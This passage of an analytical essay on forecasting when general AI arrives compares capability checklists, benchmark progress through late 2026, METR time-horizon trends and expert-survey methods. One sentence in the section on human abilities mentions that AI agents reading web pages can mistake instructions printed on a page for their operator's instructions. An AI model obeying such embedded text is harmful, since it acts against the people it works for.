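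Khoja and Hiscott's 95% threshold excludes any system that scores zero in a domain, since such a system can't get past 90%. But a system could miss four of the ten points for long-term memory storage and still pass with 96%.

### Other lists of what is missing

The Google DeepMind framework by Burnell and colleagues also lists ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions, which include planning and resisting impulses. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the eight. Burnell and colleagues would give the same tests to an AI system and to a representative sample of adults who had finished secondary school, then report the share of people the system beat on each faculty. They don't combine the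 results into a total.

Burnell and colleagues haven't scored any real system, and the profiles they publish are hypothetical. Good tests exist for parts of perception, knowledge and problem solving, but they find large gaps in the tests for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. A forecaster using their list therefore can't yet say how far away some of the components are.

A sceptic of near-term AGI has drawn up a shorter list of six unsolved research problems: hierarchical planning (breaking a job into tasks and those tasks into smaller ones), data efficiency (learning from a few examples), generalisation (coping with things the training data hardly covered), continual learning, learning from video, and reliability. The sceptic distrusts question-and-answer benchmarks and would judge progress by reading the research on each problem.

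| Ability | AGI score | Google DeepMind framework | Six research problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning after training and retaining it | Long-term memory storage, 10 points | Learning and memory, two faculties | Continual learning |
| Planning | 1 point, within reasoning | Part of executive functions | Hierarchical planning |
| Understanding video | Part of vision and working memory | Part of perception | Learning from video |
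| Not making things up | Hallucination, 4 points | Partly metacognition | Part of reliability |
| Coping with something new | Part of reasoning | Parts of learning and reasoning | Data efficiency and generalisation |
| Speed | 10 points | Measured separately | Absent |
| Social understanding | Spread over three domains | Social cognition | Absent |

Learning that lasts is prominent in all three lists. They also all include planning, video and some form of reliability, but differ in how much importance they give each. Planning, for example, is one of the six research problems but counts for only one point out of 100 in the AGI score.

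The lists also describe different kinds of thing. Those by Hendrycks and colleagues and by Burnell and colleagues cover what a system can do, whatever the method. The six problems are closer to a research agenda, and solving one could improve many abilities. Better data efficiency, for example, might make it cheaper to train a model in vision, hearing and any new occupation. This makes the six problems more useful for thinking about how long the work will take, but it is much harder to tell when researchers have solved one.

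### Human abilities as a checklist for machines

CHC theory describes how people differ from one another, but machines needn't differ from people, or from other machines, in the same ways.

The order in which AI abilities arrived is a sign of trouble for this approach. Cattell's investment hypothesis, which Jolakoski and colleagues build into their model, proposes that people use fluid intelligence, the ability to reason on the spot, to acquire knowledge. GPT-4 scored 8 out of 10 for knowledge but 0 for on-the-spot reasoning, having gained its knowledge from a vast amount of text. Anyone who expected machines to develop in the human order would have thought this combination impossible.

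Musser explains in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that a person with brain damage can lose the ability to speak or understand words and still do mathematics or play chess. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that language models have no such clean separation between language and reasoning. If Agüera y Arcas is right, a forecaster should count the two as one component.

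The map of human abilities is also incomplete, because factor analysis misses abilities that everybody shares, in people as in AI models. Nearly every adult can distinguish a boss's instruction from one printed on a poster, so no psychologist would build an intelligence test around that ability. An AI agent that reads web pages can get this wrong, with harmful results. According to Burnell and colleagues, some human abilities may not matter for machines, and machines already have abilities that people lack, such as sensing distance with lasers or producing images directly.

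Hendrycks and colleagues also award up to three points for generating images and short videos. Few well-educated adults could earn all three. Nor would most adults get top marks in several Advanced Placement exams and beat 90% of people at pattern puzzles. The standard is therefore higher than "a well-educated adult" suggests, and Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a score of 100% describes someone highly proficient across all the domains, rather than anyone with a degree.

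A list of human abilities, such as the CHC list, is a reasonable way to define a human-level target, and human tests come with human results for comparison. But forecasters also need to divide up the remaining work, and the list is poorly suited to that because developers build abilities by methods that have little to do with how people differ.

### Which gaps had closed by late 2026

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there." AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) objects that Brockman gave no definition or test, and compares Astra's results with the tests that researchers have proposed. The AGI score would be an obvious test to use, but in August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5 on their website, so current performance in the ten domains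 has to be pieced together from other benchmarks.

In 2025, reading, writing and mathematics had no gap left, and general knowledge was one point short. Astra has since scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems far harder than any in the AGI score. The general knowledge gap has probably closed, because in April 2026 GPT-5.5 achieved the highest accuracy that the independent tester Artificial Analysis (2026) had recorded on its knowledge benchmark.

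The clearest change is in adaptation, the part of on-the-spot reasoning on which GPT-5 scored zero. Hendrycks and colleagues relate it to ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which a model explores an unfamiliar environment without instructions and must work out the rules and the goal. Earlier in 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. The models often saw correctly what one action did but misunderstood how the environment worked as a whole.

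Astra scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard set-up and 99.9% with an adapter that kept the model's reasoning from one request to the next. With the adapter, it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize warns that a near-perfect score is not proof of AGI, but the 37-point difference shows that most of the remaining shortfall came from Astra losing its earlier reasoning, a problem of memory within a task.

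A model can learn many more facts and still hallucinate when it lacks an answer. GPT-5.5 showed more factual knowledge than any earlier model that Artificial Analysis had tested, but it was worse than the best models at avoiding invented answers. Khoja and Hiscott noted in 2025 that Anthropic's Claude models hallucinated far less than GPT-5 and were approaching human rates, so the problem looks solvable. But if the target is defined for one system, a single model must meet every requirement, and one model's success on hallucination doesn't count toward another's total.

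The evidence is thinnest for the senses, where GPT-5 lost the most points. In 2025 it scored 59.7% on MindCube, which tests whether a model can keep track of a space from limited views and has a pass mark of 90%. On IntPhys 2, which tests whether a model can tell if the events in a video are physically possible, the best models did only slightly better than guessing, and the pass mark is 85%. Khoja and Hiscott expected ordinary engineering to close these gaps. They also thought hearing lagged because it was a low priority, since a small company, Sesame AI, already had better voice models than the leading laboratories.

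OpenAI's main results for Astra cover reasoning, software, science, browsing, professional work and computer use. Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, which suggests that it reads screens fairly well. That score is not evidence that Astra can follow a rhythm or judge a video, and AGI Society notes that Astra has not been tested directly on several proposed dimensions of intelligence.

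| Domain | Points GPT-5 missed | State by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 1 | Probably closed |
| Reading and writing | 0 | Closed in 2025 |
| Mathematics | 0 | Closed in 2025 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 3 | Adaptation almost closed; puzzles shown as images uncertain |
| Working memory | 6 | Closed for text in 2025; uncertain for images and sound |
| Long-term memory storage | 10 | Open |
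| Long-term memory retrieval | 6 | Hallucination open, and smaller in some models |
| Visual processing | 6 | Probably smaller; size uncertain |
| Auditory processing | 4 | Uncertain |
| Speed | 7 | Uncertain |

The AGI score hardly measures reliability in the broader sense of finishing a job without error, where the gap is still wide. Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, reports that Astra can work alone for about 12 hours at a 50% success rate, but for only 70 minutes at 80%. However, Astra's results in planning and in coping with unfamiliar situations contradict the claim, made with the six-problem list, that language models had made no progress on any of the six.

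### Where continual learning stands

Hendrycks and colleagues designed the tests of long-term memory storage so that a model can't pass by rereading its recent conversation. The evaluator presents some information, gives the model 48 hours' or a week's worth of other experience, and then tests it in a new session without tools such as internet search. GPT-4 and GPT-5 failed all of these tests, which include putting names to faces, repeating a phone number, retelling a 3,000-word story, and applying a user's preference for the Oxford comma without a reminder.

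In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd expected GPT-5.4 to score higher than GPT-5, especially on memory, when run inside an agentic harness, the software that lets a model use tools and work through many steps. For example, a model that saves a phone number to a file can look it up the next week. Whether this counts as memory depends on the list of components, so the same product could score zero for memory on one list and quite well on another. Hendrycks and colleagues treat looking things up in stored documents as a workaround that hides the missing ability, and suggest that a real solution might keep adjusting the model itself. Burnell and colleagues would test a system together with its built-in tools, regardless of how it remembers.

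Notes help less with improvement through practice. After a month on a company's books, an accountant works faster and makes fewer mistakes, partly through habits they couldn't write down. Burnell and colleagues observed in March 2026 that many systems still learn only during training or from the text in front of them. Astra can invent its own notation for an unfamiliar task, but according to Huxiu it discards the notation afterwards and can't build on it in the next task. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* declares that Astra meets the consultancy's definition of AGI, but concedes that current models don't adapt to a user's preferences over months.

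A forecaster could reasonably split continual learning into two rows. One is remembering facts and instructions between sessions, which already has a partial substitute, and ordinary engineering may provide the rest. The other is getting better at a job by doing it, which has no comparable substitute. The six-year guess in the invented example applies to this second row.

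## How fast have the components been built so far?

Forecasters have no trend to extend for the harder half of continual learning, getting better at a job by doing it, because no score for it has changed. Robin Hanson gets around this kind of problem by asking people who have spent decades on a subject how far it has come. His method needs no benchmark, and it produces some of the latest predicted arrival dates for general AI.

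### Asking the veterans

Hanson, an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993, went back to a conference on probability in AI in 2012, 21 years after presenting his own work on the subject. He guessed in *AI Progress Estimate* that in twenty years the field had covered 5 to 10% of the distance from its starting point to human-level ability. A few others there with twenty years' experience roughly agreed. He kept asking experts in other subfields the same question as he met them, until 2017.

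If a field covered a fraction *f* of the distance in *t* years, the whole distance takes *t*/*f* years at the same pace, so

remaining years = *t*/*f* − *t*

For 5% in 20 years, that is 20/0.05 − 20, or 380 years. For 10% it is 180.

Hanson asks people to judge progress in their field as researchers understood it twenty years earlier. Otherwise they could redefine the field around whatever had worked, and it would always seem to have made a lot of progress. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014, later extended) lists the answers. The last column below shows the formula's result for some of them.

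| Year | Expert | Subfield | Distance covered in 20 years | Years left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Melanie Mitchell | Reasoning by analogy | 5% | 380 |
| 2012 | Murray Shanahan | Knowledge representation | 10% | 180 |
| 2013 | Claire Cardie | Language | 20% | 80 |
| 2013 | Boi Faltings | Constraint satisfaction, such as timetabling | Already past human level | 0 |
| 2014 | Aaron Dollar | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Over 1,980 |
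| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Language | 10% | 180 |
| 2016 | Jeff Legault | Robotics | 5% | 380 |
| 2017 | Thore Husfeldt | Explanations that people can understand | Under 0.5% | Over 3,980 |

Dividing by a small fraction magnifies any error in it. Probably nobody can tell from memory whether a field has come 5% or 10% of the way, yet that difference changes the forecast by two centuries.

Cardie's answer about language implied human-level ability in about 2093, and Kautz's implied it in about 2196, but by 2025 GPT-5 had full marks for reading and writing in the AGI score. Although those marks don't cover everything that a language researcher of the 1990s hoped for, a difference in definitions can hardly explain an error of that size. Kautz had noticed that progress sped up in the five years before 2016, but the formula doesn't take that into account.

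### From 32 years to 372

AI Impacts, a project that studies when AI might reach human level, applied the formula to Hanson's answers and to a larger survey it ran in 2016. In that survey, it asked machine learning researchers how far their area had come since they started working in it, as a share of the total progress needed from that starting point for software to match people at the tasks the area studies. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI) gives these medians, all counted from 2020.

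| Whose answers | Responses | Median years from 2020 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson's experts | About 15 | 372 | 2392 |
| 2016 survey, all | 107 | 36 | 2056 |
| At least 20 years in the subfield | 8 | 142 | 2162 |
| At least 10 years | 38 | 86 | 2106 |
| Under 10 years | 69 | 24 | 2044 |
| Machine learning as a whole | 69 | 32 | 2052 |
| Narrow subfields | 70 | 44 | 2064 |

The estimate of 372 years is based entirely on one typical answer of 5% in 2012. It is the formula's result for that answer, minus the eight years from 2012 to 2020.

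Much of the gap between the two surveys comes from differences in the respondents' experience. Hanson asked only people with twenty years in a field, and in the 2016 survey, the answers of the eight people with that much experience also imply a long wait. Acceleration could produce this pattern even if everyone judged the past correctly. Suppose a field covers 2% of the distance in one decade and 10% in the next. Someone who has watched for twenty years reports 12%, and the formula gives 147 more years. A colleague who arrived ten years later reports slightly over 10% in half the time, which gives 88. The 2016 survey's figures, counted from that year, are 146 years for people with at least twenty years' experience and 90 for people with at least ten.

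That match is partly luck, since eight responses are too few to estimate a median to within a decade. But 67% of the respondents in 2016 said that progress in their area was speeding up, as did four of the nine people who answered that question for Hanson. AI Impacts also suggests another explanation, that newcomers may overrate the progress they have seen, and the survey can't distinguish this from real acceleration.

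Hanson and AI Impacts also covered different subfields. Hanson's list includes reasoning by analogy and knowledge representation, which nobody named in the 2016 AI Impacts survey because it covered only machine learning researchers. If general AI needs those older subjects, Hanson's small sample deserves more weight than its size suggests.

The figures for broad and narrow subfields are harder to make sense of. If machine learning as a whole reached human level, its branches presumably would have too, yet the estimate for broad subfields is twelve years earlier than the one for narrow subfields. The counts of 69 and 70 also add up to more than the 107 responses used, so either some people are counted twice or one of the numbers is wrong. Given these problems, a forecaster shouldn't rely on the twelve-year gap.

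The more serious problem for a component count is that every row is based on the assumption that human-level AI arrives when the *median* subfield reaches human level. A system that needs every component can't be completed until the slowest one is ready. Hanson accepts this and says that broadly capable AI would probably take longer than his two to four centuries.

### What 372 more years of growth would involve

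Mark Xu, drawing on interviews with the researcher Carl Shulman, argues that Hanson's calculation must be wrong because it leads to an absurd result. Hanson's experts judged the pace of progress over twenty years in which the computing power available for AI research grew about a thousandfold. Extending that pace for 372 years means extending the growth too, which would multiply computing power by about 10^56.

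Xu and Shulman also make a more careful estimate, which ignores the recent surge in AI budgets. If the world economy grows 3.5% a year for 372 years, developers can spend about 10^5 times as much on their largest training run. If the price of computation keeps falling tenfold every 7.7 years, each dollar buys about 10^48 times as much computation. Multiplying the two gives a run with about 10^53 times as much computation. Training GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10^23 operations, so the largest run at the end of the period would take about 10^76.

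Cotra's most demanding biological yardstick is the whole of evolution, with a central estimate of about 10^41 operations. Hanson's figures imply that engineers who know what they are trying to build would need 10^35 times the computation that natural selection used to produce people by trial and error. Even if erasing each bit took only the minimum energy that physics allows, all the energy that has ever reached Earth couldn't power that computation. Xu and Shulman know that chip prices can't fall for long enough to make it affordable. They argue that a forecast which depends on such growth in computation contains a mistake.

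They think the mistake is to assume that the feeling of progress grows linearly with time. If $1 grows at 10% a year towards a target of $10 billion, it reaches $1 billion, a tenth of the target, after 217 years. Hanson's formula then predicts that the rest will take another 1,957 years, but it takes only 24. Similarly, an AI with a chimpanzee's abilities would strike most people as much less than 90% of the way to a human, yet chimpanzees appeared after more than 99% of the time that evolution took to produce us.

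Hanson could reply by accepting that human-level AI needs tens of orders of magnitude more computing power. He has argued elsewhere that better algorithms come largely from better hardware, because cheap computing lets researchers try ideas that used to be too expensive, and that exponential hardware growth has roughly linear effects. He also sometimes measures the remaining distance in doublings of the economy instead of years. But he would have to explain why deliberate design is so much less efficient than evolution, and fifteen conversations are weak evidence for such a large difference.

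A lack of computing power seems to have held back progress in language, since models gained so much of their knowledge from being larger. It may not be what holds back continual learning, where GPT-5 still scored zero despite whatever extra computing went into it. If nobody knows how to build a component, a faster computer only runs the wrong program sooner, and we can infer little about the pace of progress from the thousandfold growth in computing power.

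The reductio is much weaker against the shorter estimates. For the 2016 veterans' estimate of 142 years, the same arithmetic ends at about 10^43 operations, only about a hundred times Cotra's central estimate for evolution. Over a few decades, the main difficulty is money, since the computing used for the largest models at one stage grew tenfold a year and no developer could afford to keep that up for thirty years.

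### Timing the tasks

Since 2025, forecasters have had a better record of past progress than memory for at least one kind of work. Kwa, West and colleagues introduced METR's time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They timed people with relevant expertise on software and research tasks that took between one second and 16 hours, then gave the same tasks to AI models.

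The method assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises with the logarithm of the time a person needs. If *p* is a model's chance of success, *t* the human time and *h* the model's horizon, METR fits the curve

ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)] = β × log₂(*h*/*t*)

When *t* equals *h*, the right-hand side is zero and *p* is 50%. The slope, β, measures how fast success falls as tasks get longer. On METR's tasks, β averages about 0.6, so each doubling of length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. With that slope, a model's 80% horizon is about a fifth of its 50% horizon.

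A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a human. People often misread it as how long a model can work alone, but a model that finishes a two-hour task usually does so several times faster. The model's odds of success also vary between tasks of that length, rather than being even on every one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human testers are skilled, with about five years' experience on average, but they start each task with little context, like a new employee. Someone who already knew the project might need far less time.

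The doubling time has shortened from the long-run trend of seven months. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put it at around 185 days in 2024 and 135 in 2025. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported about 3.6 months, or 110 days, on METR's tasks, which largely involve software. Public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

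Forecasters who followed this trend closely still underestimated it. In spring 2026, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* asked a panel for the longest 80% horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year, and the experts' median was 3.4 hours. By 8 May, before the survey had closed, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) withdrew a January forecast after seven weeks. Its median for the best 50% horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours, and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to Cotra's original median, but the comparison is loose because the tasks had changed.

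Cotra's example also shows how poorly METR could measure the best models by then. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because METR's tasks were barely hard enough to test it. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

METR's estimate of the doubling time seems more certain than its estimates of the time horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times, which METR had treated as exact. No variation changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. A systematic error in the human times, however, could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months at the latest pace, which is tolerable for a forecaster. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave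 its hardest tasks to its best testers, because the long tasks would then look shorter than they should. This possible bias remains untested.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that some doublings of the time horizon were easier to achieve than others. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, tasks that take a person thirty minutes were hardly more difficult than tasks that take two. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases, and part of the earlier growth took little improvement in the systems. Outside that range, difficulty rises with task length roughly as METR assumes, so the finding casts doubt on the older data more than on the present trend.

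These rates can replace one of the guesses in the example of the invented research assistant, a median estimate of four years to learn to run a month-long project with 80% reliability. A working month is about 167 hours, which is 5.7 doublings from Mythos's 3 hours 6 minutes in May 2026. At 3.6 months each, those doublings would take until early 2028. Starting from the 70 minutes reported for GPT-6 Astra in September gives late 2028. Either way, the trend cuts the four years roughly in half, but only for a month of well-specified work that a computer can mark, and few research assistants' jobs fit that description.

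### Slower components

A forecaster needs a rate of progress for every row of the table, and software may have the fastest. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the time-horizon method to existing benchmarks in other fields. The last column here shows how long a tenfold gain would take at each doubling time.

| Domain | Horizon in 2025 | Doubling time | Time to grow tenfold |
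|---|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics and science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months | 7 to 20 months |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar | Similar |
| Driving (Tesla) | Not comparable | About 20 months | About 5½ years |

Computer use was far behind the leading components but improving at the same speed, which put it about two years behind them. The OSWorld benchmark paper found that over three-quarters of the failures it examined involved inaccurate mouse clicks. A gap like that may close quickly once somebody works on it, so it is not evidence that computer use is deeply hard.

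METR estimates that the length of task Tesla's self-driving system can complete has doubled every twenty months. It used reports from Tesla owners and counted an hour without a human taking over as success at an hour-long task. Owners may switch the system on only where they expect it to cope, and the estimate covers only Tesla. METR thinks Waymo is probably far ahead, but Waymo doesn't publish the necessary data. At Tesla's rate, a component would need about twelve years to go from tasks of one hour to tasks of a working month, compared with a little over two years at the latest rate for software tasks.

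The evidence for robot hands is even weaker. Hanson's two robotics experts reported progress of under 1% and 5% in twenty years. At those rates, the remaining work would take 380 years or more. That looks far too long because both experts had seen recent acceleration, but they gave no better number. A forecast for a target that includes physical work would therefore need a very wide interval in the row for robot hands. The AGI score's target doesn't include physical work, so its forecast doesn't need that row.

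GPT-5 lost more points on handling images and sound than on anything else. The method doesn't work for this component because, as METR found, the length of a video barely predicts how hard a question about it will be. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions on videos under two minutes and 67% on videos of half an hour to an hour. Extrapolating from those scores gives a "horizon" of more than 1,000 minutes, which means very little. A forecaster has to use percentage scores instead.

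METR found no domain in which growth was clearly slower than exponential. But it could only study fields with benchmarks, and people tend to write benchmarks for abilities that look likely to improve soon. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics. Because a computer can check the answers in these fields, developers can use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for each success, at little cost. METR's November update added tasks that require judgement, and models did worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and its staff found none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

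### How much AI speeds up the building

All these rates come from a period when people did most of the building. AI now does some of it, and if its share grows, components could arrive faster than they did in the past. The AI 2027 forecast accounts for such a speed-up in its dates.

The most detailed figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026). In October, OpenAI's agents working without human help finished an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give the agents, so better delegation could account for part of the gain.

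Fitting METR's curve to those four percentages, with the midpoint of each band on a logarithmic scale as the task length, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling roughly every five months. This crude estimate from two points suggests that progress on real research work is similar in kind to progress on METR's tasks but somewhat slower. METR's horizon of 27 hours is about twelve times as long as the October figure, a gap of about 13 months at METR's pace.

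Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, draws a harsher conclusion from the same OpenAI data and similar figures published by Google. Naam calculates that, at 80% success, estimates based on METR's trend are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's, and that the gap is widening. The 80% level may exaggerate the difference. If one delegated task in five is impossible as written, no model can ever reach 80%, while the 50% horizon is affected much less. But Naam is right that a benchmark horizon overstates the length of job an AI can do at work. Forecasts that equate the two will be too early, by about a year on the crude estimate above and by more if the gap keeps growing.

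Finishing tasks doesn't necessarily speed up research, since a laboratory can save hours on coding and still wait weeks for an experiment. The best estimate of the overall effect comes from METR, which had unusual access to Anthropic. As The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports, METR found Anthropic's models improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. Nobody ran a controlled experiment, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

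A survey of 101 OpenAI researchers points the same way. The median respondent would have given up 40% of the team's staff to keep the best agents for three months. If that was an honest estimate, six people with agents do as much work as ten without them, a gain of about two-thirds per person. The Rundown AI also relays a figure published by Anthropic, that the share of the company's research and development led by Claude rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. "Led" means that the model completed most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervised, and Claude produced some of the ratings behind the figure.

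A speed-up of 1.9 would cut the six years guessed for continual learning to 3.2, or to 4.6 if only half the work benefits. For rows with a measured trend, dividing by 1.9 would count AI's help twice, because AI was already helping during the 3.6-month doubling. Only a further increase in the speed-up would justify shortening those estimates.

AI agents help with some kinds of work more than others. Between August and mid-October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI's agents succeeded without help 79% of the time when they monitored training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time when they wrote code for running finished models and serving them to users. If Khoja and Hiscott are right that visual reasoning needs only ordinary engineering, building it involves a lot of training and monitoring of training runs. For continual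 learning, somebody first has to pick a promising idea, and OpenAI's researchers complained about their agents' research judgement. OpenAI said in an earlier report, in September, that people still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue, and that overall progress probably wouldn't keep up with its measures of activity.

That division of labour may not last. When asked about some of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, the researchers credited them to people. But they said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights about training for GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed two months later. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their edge in ideas.

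## How long does a component take when nobody yet knows how to build it?

A forecaster has to estimate when the missing ideas will be found, whether by people or by machines. Measured rates of progress don't help much, because they come from work in which researchers knew roughly what to try next.

### Effort and insight

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, distinguish "grind", work that takes lots of effort and money, from "insight", which takes a new and unexpected idea. People predict grind fairly well. A video game takes creative design, art, programming and a lot of testing, yet studios' release dates tend to be only somewhat optimistic. Moore's law, the steady exponential growth in the number of transistors on a chip, is their extreme example of predictable grind, because the efforts of so many engineers average out to a smooth curve. They add that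 managers estimate well only when they aren't directly involved in the project, which is a reason to discount an AI company's dates for its own next breakthrough.

Armstrong and Sotala's example of a problem that needs insight was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. They could say only that its age suggested a solution wasn't close, and mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will solve such a problem. One simple rule turns age into odds by assuming that we are looking at the problem at a random point in the time it remains unsolved. In 2012, after 153 years, the rule gave an even chance that the hypothesis would remain unsolved for at least another 153 years, with an 80% interval from 17 years to nearly 1,400.

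It is harder to predict when the insights needed for general AI will arrive than when the Riemann hypothesis will be proved, because the hypothesis has been stated and nobody has yet said what the insights are. Armstrong and Sotala see one reason for optimism: several different insights might each be enough. If four independent ideas would each solve a problem, and each has a 10% chance of turning up within five years, the chance that at least one does is 34%. Each additional alternative raises the chance of success, whereas each additional necessary component lowers it. But a forecaster needs evidence that the four alternatives exist.

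A forecaster also cannot avoid the difficulty by modelling only the effort. Armstrong and Sotala would accept a forecast based on steady work only if someone had shown that steady work is enough. They found that this step is often missing from predictions of the form "computers will soon match the brain, so AI will arrive then".

They also list the conditions in which experts judge well. Breaking a problem into parts helps, which counts in favour of listing components. Prompt feedback matters even more, and someone guessing when an unknown idea will arrive gets none. (The paper is better known for finding that experts predict AI no better than amateurs. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* traces that finding to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agree. The distinction between grind and insight doesn't depend on it.)

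### Counting the insights themselves

The Median Group, a small research organisation, tried to make insight predictable by counting past examples. Its researchers listed the major technical insights behind AI, some of them as old as China's Han dynasty, and built an interactive forecasting model on the list. They define an insight as an advance in understanding that lets AI do more without more resources, so buying extra chips doesn't count. Epoch AI describes the calculation, which goes like this:

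1. Take the discoveries that seem at least as important as the LSTM, a 1990s design for neural networks that can carry information across long sequences.
2. Fit a straight line to the number of discoveries since 1945. Its slope is a constant rate of insights per year.
3. Choose a probability distribution for the fraction of the necessary insights that people have already found. Users can enter their own or use a Pareto distribution, which gives a lot of weight to very large totals.
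4. Extend the line, and read off the chance that the count has reached the necessary total by each date.

With a Pareto distribution, the chance that AGI needs more than *m* times the insights found so far is *m* to the power −*a*, where *a* is a number that the forecaster chooses. If the existing insights amount to *k* years' work at the current rate, the chance that AGI arrives within *t* years is

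P(*t*) = 1 − [*k*/(*k* + *t*)]^*a*

The rule for the Riemann hypothesis is the same formula with *k* = 153 and *a* = 1.

Epoch AI reports that the model gives a 4% chance of AGI by 2030, 8% by 2050 and 15% by 2100. It says the model's constant rate may make it too optimistic, if researchers found the easy insights first, or too pessimistic, if growing investment speeds up discovery.

To see how much the rate matters, we can set *k* to 70 years, *a* to 0.21 and the starting year to 2018. These values roughly fit Epoch AI's figures, but the Median Group's own settings may differ.

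| Assumption | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rough fit to the model | 3% | 8% | 15% | About 3850 |
| Insights arrive twice as fast | 6% | 13% | 22% | About 2930 |
| Insights arrive ten times as fast | 19% | 30% | 41% | About 2200 |
| Original rate, but *a* = 1 | 15% | 31% | 54% | 2088 |

Raising *a* from 0.21 to 1 brings the median date forward by more than a tenfold increase in the rate of discovery would. A forecaster who uses 0.21 accepts a 62% chance that AGI needs more than ten times as many insights as people have found so far, and a 38% chance that it needs more than a hundred times as many. With *a* = 1, those chances are 10% and 1%. We can't tell from the list of past discoveries which value is right, because the list contains only the insights already found. A median date after the year 3000 therefore comes mostly from the choice of distribution,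 and very little from the history of AI.

Epoch AI's staff were unimpressed too, giving this model 3% of their trust when they divided it among five forecasting models. Cotra's biological anchors got 50%, and Tom Davidson's "semi-informative priors" came second with 28%. Davidson treats AI research as a series of attempts that have all failed so far, rather than counting insights. He starts from Laplace's rule of succession, which puts the chance of success on the next attempt after *n* failures at 1/(*n* + 2). If each year since 1956 counts as one attempt, the chance for 2020 was 1 in 66. The rule also gives the first attempt a 50% chance, which is far too high for building AGI in 1956, so Davidson considers rules with a lower starting chance.

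The result is 6% by 2030, 11% by 2050 and 20% by 2100. It depends on what counts as an attempt. If each researcher's year of work is one attempt, a growing field makes more attempts each year and the date moves earlier.

Neither method uses information about what is missing. Epoch AI thinks the methods' late dates mostly correspond to futures in which AGI needs several unforeseen breakthroughs. A forecaster who correctly identifies the missing breakthrough has more information than these methods use.

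### One breakthrough, by name

Khoja and Hiscott sort advances in AI into three classes, then assign each gap in the AGI score to one of them.

| Class of advance | Example | Gaps assigned to it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary research and engineering | Year-on-year gains in speed and cost | Vision, hearing, speed, working memory, hallucination |
| Standard breakthrough | The first reasoning models, in 2024 | Continual learning |
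| Paradigm shift | The pretrained transformer, the design behind today's language models | None |

They have evidence for some of these assignments. Models' difficulty with on-the-spot reasoning, for example, looks like a problem with perception. The best models scored 15 to 40 points higher on a standard test of visual patterns when they got the puzzles as text descriptions instead of pictures. An engineer also found that models did much worse on enlarged versions of the ARC-AGI puzzles with the same logic, though people would hardly notice the difference.

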